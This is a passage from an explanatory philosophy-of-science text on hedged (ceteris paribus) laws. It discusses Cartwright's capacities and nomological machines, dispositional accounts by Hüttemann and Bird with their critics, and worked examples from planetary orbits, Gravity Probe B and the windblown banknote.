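Creary's rescue works because mechanics has a general law of action, but Cartwright replied that few other subjects have one. Her main example was again the study of flow, for which Lars Onsager had proposed a systematic method of combining causes in 1931. Drawing on Clifford Truesdell, a specialist in the mechanics of continuous materials, she objected that the method's rule for pairing causes with flows, taken literally, gives the wrong pairs even in simple situations. She said that in practice the choice of pairs depends on the physicist's imagination.

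Spurrett thought this missed the point, since a law of influence can be true even if nobody knows the corresponding law of action. That is correct, but a law of influence doesn't predict any outcome until someone supplies the law of action. Cartwright also doubted that the influences always exist. Suppose one cause produces E, another produces E′, and the two together produce a different effect, E″. To apply Creary's scheme, one has to find something that each cause still produces in the combined case. She wanted experimental evidence for these intermediate influences, and without it she regarded them as "shadow occurrences". Spring balances provide such evidence for forces, but many other causes have no equivalent.

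She also gave an example from quantum theory. Physicists calculate the lowest energy levels of the carbon atom in three steps. Averaging out the repulsion between electrons gives a single level. A more exact treatment of the repulsion splits that level into three. The interaction between each electron's spin and its orbital motion then splits the lowest of these into three, which makes five in all. The level that the spin interaction split is not one of the five, so the effect of the electrical repulsion alone is not part of the final effect. Spurrett replied that physicists can recover the earlier three levels by setting the spin interaction to zero.

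Both are right, because quantum theory adds the causes and not their effects. Each cause contributes a term to the atom's total energy, written as a matrix, and the levels are the characteristic values (eigenvalues) of the sum. A toy case with two causes shows the difference:

A = [1 0; 0 −1], B = [0 1; 1 0].

A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Each matrix alone gives the levels +1 and −1, but A + B gives about +1.41 and −1.41, which are not sums of the separate levels. Carbon is therefore a counterexample to Mill's claim that effects add, but there is still a rule of combination. It fits Creary's scheme if the energy terms are the influences and the equations of quantum theory are the law of action.

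Cartwright's 1979 example of poisons is a better case of causes that do not simply add. Swallowing a strong acid or a strong alkali can kill a person, but someone who swallows both may survive because they neutralize each other. Chemists can explain this by how acids and alkalis react, but not by adding up the harm that each does alone.

In the simplest mathematical form, an effect Y depends on two causes X and Z as

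Y = aX + bZ + cXZ.

If c is zero, the causes add, and experiments on each cause alone are enough to predict their combined effect. If c is not zero, the effect of X depends on how much Z is present, and may reverse. An experimenter who studies X only with Z absent, and Z only with X absent, can measure a and b but not c. For ten causes that are each either present or absent, ten tests are enough if the effects add. If the causes can interact in any way, and there is no theory of how they do, an experimenter has to test all 1,023 combinations.

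## Laws as statements about capacities

Experimenters usually test a cause alone rather than in every combination with others, and then rely on the result where other causes are also acting. For example, an engineer uses the acceleration of bodies falling in a vacuum, 9.8 metres per second squared, to work out how a parachutist falls through air. If the vacuum law only describes what bodies do in a vacuum, it is hard to see why it should help with the parachutist's fall.

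On one view, a law describes what a thing has the power to do, whether or not it does it. Philosophers call such a power a capacity, a disposition or a tendency, and Mill had something like it in mind when he wrote that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall, including the balloon that the air holds up. A power can be at work even when something prevents its usual result, as when an aspirin acts but the headache persists, so interference masks the effect without falsifying the law. Peter Lipton, who defended this view in 1999, took "glass breaks when dropped, other things being equal" to mean that glass is fragile and does not easily stop being fragile. He also thought the view explained how there can be laws whose ideal conditions never occur. For example, every massive body has the capacity to attract others, even if nothing ever moves under gravity alone.

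### Cartwright's argument from mixed cases

Cartwright argued in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989) that the general causal claims of science ascribe capacities to things, and that scientists can measure these capacities under suitable conditions. Her main argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, starts from the idea that a situation is ideal for studying a factor when every other factor is missing, because the factor's power then shows openly in what happens. Scientists then use the result to explain situations in which other factors are present. Cartwright held that this makes sense only if the factor has a fixed capacity "that it carries with it from situation to situation".

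Suppose the parachutist weighs 80 kg with her equipment. Gravity pulls her down with a force of about 785 newtons, and once she is falling at a steady speed, the air pushes her up equally hard. Her acceleration is then zero, but the engineer still needs the figure of 9.8 m/s² to calculate that steady speed. He assumes that the earth pulls on her as hard in air as it would in a vacuum, and no measurement made in a vacuum can establish that.

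The argument shows that scientists assume something stays the same between the two situations, but not that this must be a capacity. Someone who believes in component forces can say it is the force of 785 newtons, which acts on the parachutist both in a vacuum and in air. The law of gravitation is then an ordinary regularity about forces. Earman and colleagues argue along these lines and, like Rowbottom, point out that a scale can measure one force among several. Cartwright's argument is therefore stronger for causes other than forces, where perhaps nobody has found a component that stays the same.

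The assumption can also be false. When the acid and the alkali in Cartwright's example neutralize each other, neither has a capacity left to contribute, whereas two opposite forces on a particle both continue to act.

### Hüttemann's strict laws about dispositions

If laws describe capacities, they may not need a ceteris paribus clause. In *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, Hüttemann (2014) rewrites "other things being equal, all As behave in way Σ" as "all As are disposed to behave in way Σ". The rewritten law is strict because every A has the disposition, even if something prevents it from behaving in way Σ.

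He bases this on how physicists explain a whole by its parts. A molecule of carbon monoxide consists of two atoms, which rotate around their common centre and also vibrate along the line between them. Physicists first write down the energy of a body that only rotates and of one that only vibrates, and then add the two:

H = L²/2I + (P²/2μ + μω²Q²/2).

The first term is the rotational energy, where L is the angular momentum and I the moment of inertia. The bracket is the vibrational energy, where P and Q are the momentum and position of the vibrating pair, μ is its effective mass and ω its frequency. Each term describes how one kind of motion would go if the other were absent, but in the molecule both occur. Hüttemann concludes that the separate laws must describe dispositions, which manifest fully only in isolation and otherwise contribute to the behaviour of the whole.

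Hüttemann supports this by claiming that nobody could measure the spectral lines of the rotation or the vibration alone. That claim is too strong for carbon monoxide. When the molecule starts to rotate faster and its vibration does not change, it absorbs almost exactly the frequency that a pure rotator would, and radio astronomers map interstellar gas using such a line, at 115 gigahertz. Hüttemann's other example, a crystal, supports his point better. Each ion exerts forces on its neighbours, so the energy includes terms for these interactions, and no ion moves as it would alone. To explain the crystal, physicists need laws for the isolated parts, laws for how the parts interact and a law of composition, the rule for combining them.

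### Bird's blocked dispositions

Alexander Bird also bases laws on dispositions, but he thinks that many laws remain hedged. In his account, a disposition D has a stimulus S, which triggers it, and a manifestation M, which is the result. For fragility, the stimulus is a blow and the manifestation is breaking. As a first approximation, a thing has D exactly when it would yield M if it underwent S. From this it follows that

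for all x: if D(x) and S(x), then M(x),

which has the form of a strict law. Bird holds that properties have their powers essentially, a view known as dispositional essentialism. Negative charge, for instance, would not be negative charge if it did not repel other negative charges, and so the law could not have been otherwise.

The approximation fails because something can block a disposition. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) distinguishes two kinds of blocker. A fink removes the disposition as soon as the stimulus arrives. In C. B. Martin's example, a live wire is connected to a device that detects any conductor touching it and instantly cuts the power, so nobody who touches the wire gets a shock. An antidote leaves the disposition in place but interferes with the conditions it needs to take effect. Someone who swallows arsenic may survive by taking the drug dimercaprol, although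 arsenic is still poisonous. The line between the two is not always sharp. Dimercaprol works by binding to the arsenic, and *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws* (Bird 2005) counts a remedy that makes the poison itself harmless as a fink.

According to Bird, hedged laws arise because the dispositions behind them have finks and antidotes, and "other things being equal" means that these are absent. For example, a planet is disposed to travel in an ellipse around the sun, and the pull of another planet is an antidote. Bird admits that this example is somewhat contrived, since the ellipse follows from more general laws. The hedge on "arsenic makes people ill" excludes both remedies and the tolerance that some people acquire through gradual exposure.

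Dispositions that nothing can block would give strict laws, and Bird looks for them among fundamental properties, such as charge, which have no underlying structure. He argues that finks cannot occur there. A fink needs time to act, and a vase allows it that time because cracks must spread through the glass before it breaks. A fundamental property has no such inner process, so its effect must follow immediately, or at the next instant if time comes in smallest steps, and a fink has no time to act. This assumes that a delay requires an inner process. The muon, an elementary particle that decays after about two millionths of a second on average, gives some reason to doubt that assumption, although its decay needs no trigger.

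Antidotes are harder to exclude, because one can be in place long before the stimulus. In 2004 Bird called the question more open and thought that fundamental antidotes might be eliminable. By 2007, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that fundamental dispositions have few or no blockers and so give rise to strict laws. Whether he is right about forces depends on what the manifestation of charge is. Gravity does not prevent it if it is a component force, but if it is the motion of the charged body, gravity is an antidote to charge and Coulomb's law needs a ceteris paribus clause. Corry, in *Can Dispositional Essences Ground the Laws of Nature?*, finds dispositional essentialism attractive but calls its commitment to strict fundamental laws a major obstacle.

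The two accounts differ partly in what they call a law. Both accept that arsenic is poisonous and that not everyone who swallows it dies. Hüttemann would state the law as "arsenic is poisonous", which has no exceptions, whereas Bird states it as a hedged claim about what happens to people who swallow arsenic.

Outside fundamental physics, Hüttemann's rewriting does not always remove the hedge, because things can lose their dispositions. Schrenk, in *Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, gives the example of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Carbon monoxide can mask haemoglobin's capacity to bind oxygen, but damaged haemoglobin no longer has the capacity, so even "all haemoglobin is disposed to bind oxygen" is false without a hedge. The law needs one hedge for the presence of the capacity and another for its display. Lipton required only that a disposition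 be stable, and he allowed that stability comes in degrees, so there might be a continuum between laws and accidental truths. Hüttemann defends his account only for physics, where the problem is less pressing because an electron does not lose its charge.

### Whether a tendency explains what happened

John Earman and John Roberts objected in 1999 that a tendency may be present without being dominant. Citing a tendency that may or may not have produced an event does not seem to help explain why the event happened. Gravity gives two charged spheres a tendency to approach each other, but this does not explain why they are flying apart.

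Hüttemann and others reply that the explanation also includes the law of composition. The spheres have two dispositions, and the rule for adding forces determines what they do when both are present. For the carbon monoxide molecule, a corresponding rule of quantum theory combines the rotation with the vibration. A disposition is then partially manifest whenever it contributes to the result, and the rule gives the size of the contribution. This answers Earman and Roberts's objection wherever such a rule exists. Hüttemann concedes that chemistry, biology and the less fundamental parts of physics probably have no strict laws of composition, but he thinks local rules of thumb are enough if scientists can use them to work out how the contributions add up.

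The reply raises a further problem about the law of composition. If every law reflects a disposition, as Bird holds, so does this one. Dispositions can be blocked, so we need another law to determine what happens when that disposition is blocked. The new law would also reflect a disposition, and so on without end.

Hüttemann can stop the regress by taking laws of composition to be strict laws about what happens, with no underlying disposition. But then the dispositional account does not cover all laws, and it requires some laws that need neither a hedge nor a capacity. Cartwright did not accept that there are such laws. In an *Introduction* to a discussion of her book *The Dappled World* (1999), she wrote that the evidence supports rules of composition only for cases in which nothing occurs that the theory cannot represent. These rules therefore still need a hedge. That is a failure only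 if capacities were meant to remove the hedge, and Cartwright introduced them to explain why hedged laws are useful outside ideal conditions.

### How the hedge returns

Lipton thought there was a more basic difficulty, which he called "Hume's revenge" after David Hume, who distrusted talk of hidden powers. A fragile thing is, roughly, one that would break if dropped. But a fragile glass doesn't break if it lands on a pillow, so we have to specify the conditions in which it would break. These are the same conditions we couldn't spell out when we tried to complete the hedged law, so appealing to dispositions seems not to help.

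Schrenk uses Coulomb's law to show how the ceteris paribus hedge can return in the description of a capacity. On the dispositional reading, a body with charge q has the capacity to exert a force kqQ/r² on a body with charge Q. A capacity needs a trigger, or nobody could test for it, and the obvious trigger is that the second body is at distance r. But if the force appears whenever the trigger occurs, nothing ever masks the capacity, and we have an ordinary law about forces again. Cartwright held that the force does not appear when the bodies also attract each other gravitationally. To allow for this, we must describe the capacity as a power to exert the force at distance r, other things being equal. The law that charged bodies have this capacity is strict, but only because the description of the capacity now contains the hedge. The same happens if we identify the capacity with the force and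 treat acceleration as its effect.

Defining a disposition to exclude cases with blockers does not work either. Bird considers defining a poison as something that kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison. If a man takes dimercaprol, which does not counteract cobra venom, and then dies of a cobra bite, he dies because the venom is poisonous. The new definition cannot explain his death, because he had taken an antidote to another poison.

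Hüttemann specifies isolation as the trigger to keep claims about dispositions from being empty. The claim that a disposition shows itself "unless something interferes" is empty if interference means whatever stops it from showing itself. Hüttemann's version is definite because it says that the disposition shows itself when the system is entirely alone, with no other factor present, whether interfering or not. Nobody then has to list the factors that might interfere. However, no system is ever entirely alone. Hüttemann replies that the ideal case still matters because the law of composition connects it with real ones, so his answer to Lipton works only where his answer to Earman and Roberts does.

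Hüttemann also describes how to test a claim about isolated bodies without isolating one. Newton's first law states that a body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. Hüttemann compares it with an invented law that every body rotates unless a force acts on it. Evidence can favour Newton's law over the invented one even though forces act on every body we observe. If an experimenter weakens the magnetic field around a moving charged body, its path becomes straighter, and the body does not come any closer to rotating. Where an experimenter cannot reduce the disturbance, as with the sun's pull on a comet, a physicist can calculate what would happen if the sun's mass shrank to nothing. This is a weaker test than the experiment because the calculation relies on the law of gravitation and Newton's second law.

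Lipton's own answer relies on an analogy with the word "water". People could refer to water long before they knew its chemical composition, because they had samples of it. Lipton suggested that a word such as "fragile" likewise gets its meaning partly from typical cases and partly from what the world is like, even if nobody can list the conditions. Bird had proposed something similar: we see a hundred glasses break when struck, and by "normal conditions" we mean the conditions in cases like these. Schrenk asks why someone who thinks laws are regularities could not explain "other things being equal" in the same way. Lipton had some replies, but he left the details of his proposal open, and in its current form the proposal does not clearly favour capacities.

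### What carries over to a new setting

Cartwright holds that capacities are open-ended, and that things with the same capacity can behave very differently in different circumstances, so she would reject the demand for a single trigger and a single result. In one of her examples, the repulsion between two electrons brings them closer together. One electron, fixed in place, pushes the other into a magnetic field. The field bends the moving electron's path into a circle and brings it back from another side, where an insulator shields it from the repulsion. With the right distances and field strength, it comes to rest nearer to the fixed electron than it started.

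Schrenk objects that this counts too much as part of the effect. If a vase breaks and someone screams, the scream does not show that fragility has many manifestations. A capacity must have at least some definite triggers and results, or nobody could tell which capacities to include in a calculation. Cartwright seems to need this too, since she wants scientists to be able to use what they learn from an experiment in other settings. The electron example does not need open-ended capacities. The fixed electron repels the other throughout, except where the insulator prevents it, and the magnet and the insulator account for the rest of what happens.

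A capacity claim therefore implies that a thing will contribute to what happens in a new setting, provided it still has the capacity there and nothing blocks it completely. To predict the outcome, we also need to know what other factors are present and how their contributions combine. Someone who knows that electrons repel each other can expect the fixed electron to push the other one away, but cannot tell whether the two will end up closer together without knowing about the magnet and the insulator.

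## Shielded arrangements as the source of regular behaviour

Each time someone runs the apparatus with the magnet and the insulator, the moving electron comes to rest in the same place. Cartwright calls such an arrangement a nomological machine, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World* (1999), she defines it as a "fixed (enough) arrangement of components, or factors, with stable (enough) capacities". If the surroundings are also stable enough, running the machine repeatedly produces the regular behaviour that scientific laws describe. Cartwright takes capacities to be basic, whereas the traditional picture takes laws to be basic and regular behaviour to follow from them. She holds that regular behaviour appears only where things with the right capacities are in the right arrangement, by luck or by design.

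A torch battery fits each part of the definition. Its components are two electrodes and the paste between them. One electrode has the capacity to give up electrons and the other to take them in. The arrangement matters, since the same materials mixed in a bag would not light a bulb. The casing shields the battery, which will probably stop working if the casing is pierced. Current flows every time someone switches the torch on, so this is a regularity and not just a single event.

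Cartwright predicted that we would find such a machine behind every reliable regularity we understand. Even a lever counts as one, although its shielding is so obvious that nobody mentions it. She thought that such machines are rare, and that regularities are therefore rare too.

### Kepler's ellipse

People build most nomological machines, but Cartwright's main example is a natural one, the planetary system. Its components are the sun, of mass M, and one planet, of mass m, which she treats as points. They attract each other with the force

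F = −GMm/r²,

where the minus sign stands for attraction. Let φ be the angle through which the planet has travelled around the sun, and l its angular momentum, which stays constant because the force always points at the sun. If the sun is heavy enough to count as fixed, and u stands for 1/r, Newton's second law becomes

d²u/dφ² + u = GMm²/l².

The right-hand side is constant, and the solution is

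u = (GMm²/l²)(1 + e cos φ).

If e is less than 1, this is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The value of e depends on how the planet was moving at the start, and a planet that moves too fast escapes from the sun. The arrangement therefore has to include the planet's speed as well as its distance. If a third body also pulls on the planet, the equation gains a term that changes as that body moves, and the exact ellipse is no longer a solution. This is why the shielding condition requires that no other massive body or disturbing factor be present.

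No wall can block gravity, so a planet's orbit around the sun is shielded only by the distance and small mass of other bodies. Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has about a thousandth of the sun's mass. When Mars is closest to it, Jupiter accelerates Mars about one six-thousandth as much as the sun does. Jupiter also accelerates the sun in the same direction, about half as much as it accelerates Mars, and only the difference alters the path of Mars around the sun. This disturbance is so small that Kepler could fit an ellipse to the orbit of Mars using naked-eye observations.

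The small pulls of the other planets add up, however, and turn Mercury's ellipse by about 530 seconds of arc per century, of which Jupiter is responsible for about 150. Relativistic effects turn it by another 43, which Le Verrier tried to explain by an unseen planet, Vulcan. These effects would occur even if Mercury and the sun were alone in the universe, so Kepler's first law would not be exactly true even of a perfectly shielded planet.

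Jupiter's mass also matters when Jupiter is part of the machine. According to Kepler's third law, T²/a³ has the same value for every planet, where T is the planet's orbital period and a is half the long axis of its ellipse. In Newton's theory, the value is 4π²/[G(M + m)], which depends slightly on the planet's own mass, m. Jupiter therefore completes its orbit of nearly twelve years about two days sooner than a very light planet would at the same distance.

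An astronomer who wants more accuracy can describe a larger machine that includes Jupiter and add its pull to the sun's. Astronomers eventually did this for Uranus, whose orbit did not fit their original machine because it left out Neptune, which nobody had yet seen. Richard Feynman took the discovery of Neptune to show how confidence in a law can lead to new findings. Cartwright replied that the astronomers had misdescribed the circumstances, since an unknown planet was breaking the shielding condition. She conceded that they had to assume Neptune attracts Uranus as other masses do, but said that an assumption weaker than universality would have been enough. She is right as a matter of logic, but the law worked for a body that nobody had observed, which is some evidence that it holds beyond the cases already modelled.

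### Gravity Probe B

Few experiments have been shielded as heavily as Gravity Probe B, a satellite that Stanford University developed with NASA to test general relativity. According to the theory, the axis of a spinning gyroscope in orbit slowly changes direction for two reasons. The earth's mass curves the space-time that the gyroscope moves through (the geodetic effect), and the earth's rotation drags space-time around with it (frame-dragging). In a polar orbit, the two changes are at right angles, so one instrument can measure both. The predicted drifts were 6,606.1 milliarcseconds a year for the geodetic effect and 39.2 for frame-dragging. At the frame-dragging rate, the axis would take about 33 million years to turn full circle.

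While the satellite was still under development, Cartwright called it the one experiment she knew of that aimed to control disturbing factors directly, one by one, when most physicists rely on some general form of shielding. As Everitt, DeBra and colleagues (2011), in *Gravity Probe B*, report, the team listed 133 disturbing terms and set a limit on each. The gyroscopes were four quartz spheres, 38 millimetres across, with a superconducting coating. If a sphere's centre of mass lies a distance δr from the point of support, any sideways acceleration f twists it. To keep the drift below Ω₀ = 0.1 milliarcseconds a year, the engineers needed

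δr/r < 2vΩ₀/5f,

where r is the radius of the sphere and v, about 9 metres per second, is the speed of its surface. On the ground, f is the full acceleration due to gravity, and δr would have to be far smaller than an atomic nucleus. In orbit, the satellite used small jets of helium gas to follow one of the gyroscopes and so cancel the drag of the thin air. This reduced f to a hundred-billionth of its value on the ground, and the permitted δr rose to about 11 nanometres, which the engineers could achieve.

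The team called its seven most important requirements the "near zeroes":

| Disturbing factor | Limit | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of the centre of mass (δr/r) | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2–5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Departure from a perfect sphere | 55 nm | under 33 nm |
| Sideways acceleration | 10⁻¹¹ g | 10⁻¹¹ g |
| Gas pressure | 10⁻¹¹ torr | under 10⁻¹⁴ torr |
| Magnetic field trapped in the sphere | 9 microgauss | 0.2–3 microgauss |
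| Electric charge on the sphere | 10⁸ electrons | under 10⁸ electrons |
| Uneven voltage on the surface (electric dipole) | 10⁻¹⁵ coulomb-metres | not met |

Liquid helium kept the instrument at 1.8 degrees above absolute zero, and superconducting shields kept out magnetic fields. The spacecraft also rolled about its axis every 77.5 seconds to average out some of the remaining disturbances. Cartwright had pointed to this planned roll as a sign that even here the physicists could not control every cause.

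The satellite collected data from August 2004 to August 2005. Everitt and colleagues measured a geodetic drift of 6,601.8 ± 18.3 milliarcseconds a year and a frame-dragging drift of 37.2 ± 7.2 (margins are one standard error). Both agree with the predictions. The geodetic result is accurate to 0.28 per cent and the frame-dragging result to 19 per cent. Frame-dragging values from the four individual gyroscopes ranged from 16.1 ± 29.7 to 49.3 ± 11.4. The team had aimed for an error of about 0.5 milliarcseconds a year, but missed this target mainly because of unforeseen electrostatic forces.

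Small patches on a metal surface can differ slightly in voltage. Before the launch, the team had studied how such patches on the spheres would interact with the voltages that held the spheres up, but had not expected them to interact with patches on the housing. In orbit, whenever a gyroscope's axis was out of line with the spacecraft's, the forces between the patches twisted the gyroscope 200 to 500 times harder than its imperfect shape alone would have. They also made the axis jump by as much as 100 milliarcseconds within a day or two when the gyroscope's wobble came into resonance with the spacecraft's roll. Frame-dragging would take more than two and a half years to produce a change that large.

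During the last 46 days of the mission, the team pointed the spacecraft away from its guide star at a series of known angles and measured how strongly each gyroscope responded. In the analysis, the drift in the two directions was then

north–south: geodetic drift + kμ(west–east) + jumps,

west–east: frame-dragging drift − kμ(north–south) + jumps,

where μ is the misalignment in the direction named in brackets and k is the measured strength of the twist. To calculate the jumps, the team had to know exactly how each sphere was wobbling, and could track this only because a little magnetic flux had remained trapped in its coating. This was one of the disturbing factors that the engineers had tried to reduce to zero, and without it the calculation would have been impossible. A second method of analysis, which did not need to model the twist from misalignment, gave consistent results for two of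 the four gyroscopes.

Gravity Probe B took more than 47 years and cost 750 million dollars, according to *Finally, results from Gravity Probe-B* (2011), so it supports Cartwright's view that precise regularities are hard to obtain. When the shielding failed, the physicists calculated the disturbance and subtracted it, assuming that the relativistic drift was still present as one contribution among several. They did not conclude that general relativity had stopped applying to the gyroscopes.

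Another test of frame-dragging relied much more on calculation. Ground stations use lasers to track the LAGEOS satellites, which are dense metal spheres. Frame-dragging slowly turns the planes of their orbits, but the earth's uneven shape turns them more than ten million times as fast, and nobody can screen out that effect. Physicists used detailed maps of the earth's gravity to calculate it and subtract it. *Was Einstein Right?* (2014) reports that the remainder confirmed general relativity to within 5 to 10 per cent, a more precise result than Gravity Probe B's. Cartwright can accept this, because she requires only that a theory be able to represent every relevant factor, and gravitational theory can represent the earth's shape.

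### What the hedge refers to

Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, propose that "other things being equal, L" implies that L holds relative to the successful operation of a nomological machine that produces it. On this reading, the hedge ties the law to a particular arrangement and excludes whatever would disturb it. For example, aspirin cures headaches only if someone with a headache and the right physiology swallows it.

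Their main example is a programme against child malnutrition in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It gave mothers money and taught them about nutrition, and malnutrition fell markedly. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law managed the family's money and men did the shopping. It failed because the kind of family that had made it work was missing, not because something interfered with it as a magnet interferes with a loaded thread. A randomized trial can show that a programme helped the families who took part, but not which features of those families made this possible, so on its own it is a poor guide to where else the programme will work. Pemberton and Cartwright conclude that hedged laws are "local and fragile".

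A statistician could reach the same conclusion by adding a variable for who buys the food. They accept this, but think it distracts from how the arrangement works. They also say they are giving only a necessary condition for a hedged law to be true, not a full account of its meaning. This caution is sensible, because "successful operation" would be empty if it meant only that the machine produces L. The proposal has content when someone can describe the parts independently of the result, as nutritionists can describe a family's shopping habits.

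### The banknote and the patchwork of laws

Pemberton and Cartwright do not say what happens where there is no machine. Cartwright's answer in *The Dappled World* was that there may be no law at all. In the book's opening passage, quoted in *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright*, she wrote, "The laws that describe this world are a patchwork, not a pyramid." On this view, each system of laws covers a limited domain, and the systems need not fit together. She later wrote that in some situations "what happens happens by hap".

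Her best-known example is Neurath's windblown banknote, which he used in 1933 to argue only that a physicist may predict where the note will land less well than a behaviourist psychologist predicts the result of a conditioning experiment. A US banknote weighs about a gram, and a wind of 5 metres per second that hits it flat pushes on it almost twenty times as hard as gravity pulls. If the note turns edge-on, the push nearly disappears. The disturbing force on the note therefore changes from moment to moment and can be much larger than the force in the simple model, whereas for Mars it was between a few thousandths and a few hundredths of a per cent of the modelled force.

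Cartwright imagined giving the problem to an expert in fluid dynamics, who would immediately ask whether the note was folded or flat, crisp or crumpled. She did not doubt that the expert could build a usable model with the answers. But she doubted that fluid dynamics has enough of the right questions for every real case. She also doubted that a successful model would bring the note under Newton's laws, since she regarded fluid dynamics as a separate discipline. This second doubt is hard to sustain, because the standard equations for a viscous fluid come from applying F = ma to each small volume of it. She was right that more than mechanics goes into them, since they also depend on an assumption about the fluid's internal friction that mechanics alone does not supply.

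People can draw three conclusions of very different strength from the banknote example: we cannot calculate where it will land, we have no evidence that F = ma holds for it, or F = ma does not hold for it. Neurath claimed only the first, which nobody in this debate disputes.

Cartwright argued that we also lack evidence. In a passage from 2000 that Hoefer quotes, she based this on a principle about induction. If all of a theory's successes lie within a clear boundary, and we have good reason to think the boundary matters, we should not extend the theory beyond it without a compelling reason. She drew the boundary around the situations that fit the theory's models.

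Showing that F = ma fails for the banknote would require measuring the net force on it and finding that its acceleration did not match, and Cartwright cites no such measurement. She presents the patchwork view as a bet. She says that if she had independent assurance that laws govern everything, she could think of many reasons why our science is still patchy, but judging from the world as she finds it, "the wiser bet is for the dappled world".

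She also acknowledged an internal problem with the view. If separate systems of laws govern different domains, something must keep them from contradicting each other where both apply. She compared two creation stories. In one, God writes the laws of physics and everything else follows. In the other, he writes down every regularity separately, and St Peter has the enormous task of finding a starting arrangement on which they all come out true. She said that God might still have preferred the second way, but this does not explain how St Peter could find such an arrangement.

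### Whether success supports universal laws

Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism* (2008), defended universal laws, starting with the hydrogen atom. Physicists can solve Schrödinger's equation exactly for one proton and one electron, and the permitted energies are −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that drops from the third level to the second should therefore emit light of about 1.89 electronvolts, and hydrogen does have a red line at that energy. Physicists get this result without adjusting the model. But if we knew only that protons and electrons have the capacity to attract each other, we would expect them to collide. Hoefer concluded that the equation explains what the atom does and that talk of capacities adds little.

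Hoefer exaggerated slightly when he said that the match is precise. Under high magnification, the red line is a group of lines very close together, and Schrödinger's equation does not predict this splitting. The solution is also for an atom on its own, so Cartwright could count it as a well-shielded machine. The example is still a problem for her account of capacities, because physicists calculate the atom's structure using an energy term in an equation, and that term does not resemble a tendency of two bodies to move together.

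Hoefer also objected that Cartwright's principle about induction came close to allowing belief in a law only where we have already shown that it holds, which would not be induction. To satisfy her that Schrödinger's equation holds inside the cylinder of a car engine, a physicist would have to write down the energy terms for the burning fuel and calculate the result. That amounts to reducing engine chemistry to physics, and a fundamentalist can believe in universal laws without believing that anyone could carry out such a reduction. Hoefer found it simpler to suppose that a hydrogen atom obeys the same laws in a spectrometer and in a living room, since matter everywhere consists of the same few kinds of particle.

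In her reply, printed with his chapter, Cartwright said that a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the relevant features of a situation, whether or not that situation is in a laboratory. An atom in a living room is subject to different influences from one in a spectrometer, and she thought it far from simple to assume that physics can represent all those influences. The strict rules for applying its concepts make physics so good at prediction, but they may also limit where it applies.

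This reply narrows the dispute between Cartwright and Hoefer to whether anything in the wind or the burning fuel affects the outcome in a way that physics cannot represent. Cartwright does not name such a factor, and Hoefer does not prove that there is none, although the physicist Sean Carroll has since argued from quantum field theory that everyday matter leaves no room for one. Hoefer faces a further difficulty because he admits that quantum mechanics and general relativity are both false as they stand, so nobody has yet written down the universal laws he believes in. He says that if physics were already finished, he would have to concede that Cartwright's view was more accurate.

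Cartwright's example of optical fibres shows where she and fundamentalists disagree. Pulses of light normally spread out as they travel along a fibre. But the light also changes the fibre's refractive index slightly, which narrows the pulse. If the fibre and the laser suit each other, the two effects cancel and the pulse keeps its shape over long distances. A scientist who had seen only such fibres might wrongly think that stable pulses were typical of all fibres that absorb little light. Cartwright asked how many other prized phenomena depend in this way on conditions that we have created, much as Ian Hacking had argued that physicists create many of the effects they study. She acknowledged that a more general theory of light and matter explains why the pulses are stable in some fibres and not in others. A fundamentalist expects a more general theory to explain every such case. Cartwright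 does not think that the success of a local theory needs a universal one to explain it ("Theories are successful where they are successful, and that's that"), though she accepts a general theory if there is direct evidence for it.

Cartwright (2022), in *Dethroning the Queen*, took the same view of physics as a whole. She was "hugely sceptical" that physicists could explain real outcomes from facts of physics alone, even with more time or computing power.

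### Where the boundary lies

If laws hold only inside nomological machines, there should be a fact about which systems are machines. The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy objected in 2003 that this depends on the question someone asks. An example that Pemberton and Cartwright use for another purpose illustrates the problem. A machine for catching practice throws a cricket ball over the boundary of the field whenever someone presses the button, despite wind, rain and insects. It is reliable if the question is whether the ball will reach the boundary, but if the question is which blade of grass the ball will land on, the result is as unpredictable as the banknote. Similarly, the planets move regularly over a century, but over a hundred million years an error of 15 metres in the earth's position today grows to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the earth to the sun.

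It would be strange if a law of motion held of the cricket ball when we asked one question and failed when we asked the other. So the line between machines and everything else seems to follow what we can predict, and it is poor evidence about where laws stop holding. Cartwright's definition partly allows for this, since "fixed (enough)" and "stable (enough)" must mean enough for some purpose. She can still hold that each theory covers only the factors it can represent, whatever question we ask. But then she cannot infer from a system's irregular behaviour alone that a theory fails to cover it.

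In *The Reach of the Law*, Lipton asked what it would mean for the world to be "dappled", or subject to laws only in places. If a law is an exceptionless pattern among observable properties, he thought, almost everyone already agrees that the world is dappled. He imagined boxes on which a blue light sometimes follows a green one. The boxes may be wired differently, so nobody should expect the pattern to hold for every box, but a deeper law could still govern all of them. Cartwright's thesis is more controversial if laws can also concern forces and capacities. It might then mean that different laws hold in different regions, or that some regions have no laws at all. Cartwright accepted the second reading as her central thesis.

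Lipton thought the arguments for the view that laws hold only in shielded arrangements were weak. Capacities do interact in complicated ways, and food that goes bad loses its capacity to nourish, but such changes may also follow laws. If complexity ruled out laws, it would rule them out everywhere, because shielding is a matter of degree and no laboratory completely excludes gravity, dust or friction. Cartwright's answer is that imperfectly shielded machines produce "shaky regularities". This fits the record of Gravity Probe B, but it makes the boundary between law and no law gradual instead of sharp.

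The remaining argument is that scientists have tried and failed to model many situations. They may have failed because there are no laws to find, or because we are not clever enough to find them. Lipton asked whether scientists would have done better if laws did govern everything. If the wind in a city square is too complicated for us in either case, our failure to model it is no evidence that it is lawless. The same test weakens the case for universal laws, since the planets might have been just as predictable in a world where other things followed no law. He concluded that neither the successes nor the failures of science are much evidence about whether laws cover everything. If he is right, Cartwright can still say that we lack evidence for F = ma in the banknote's case, but she has no good reason to bet that it fails there.

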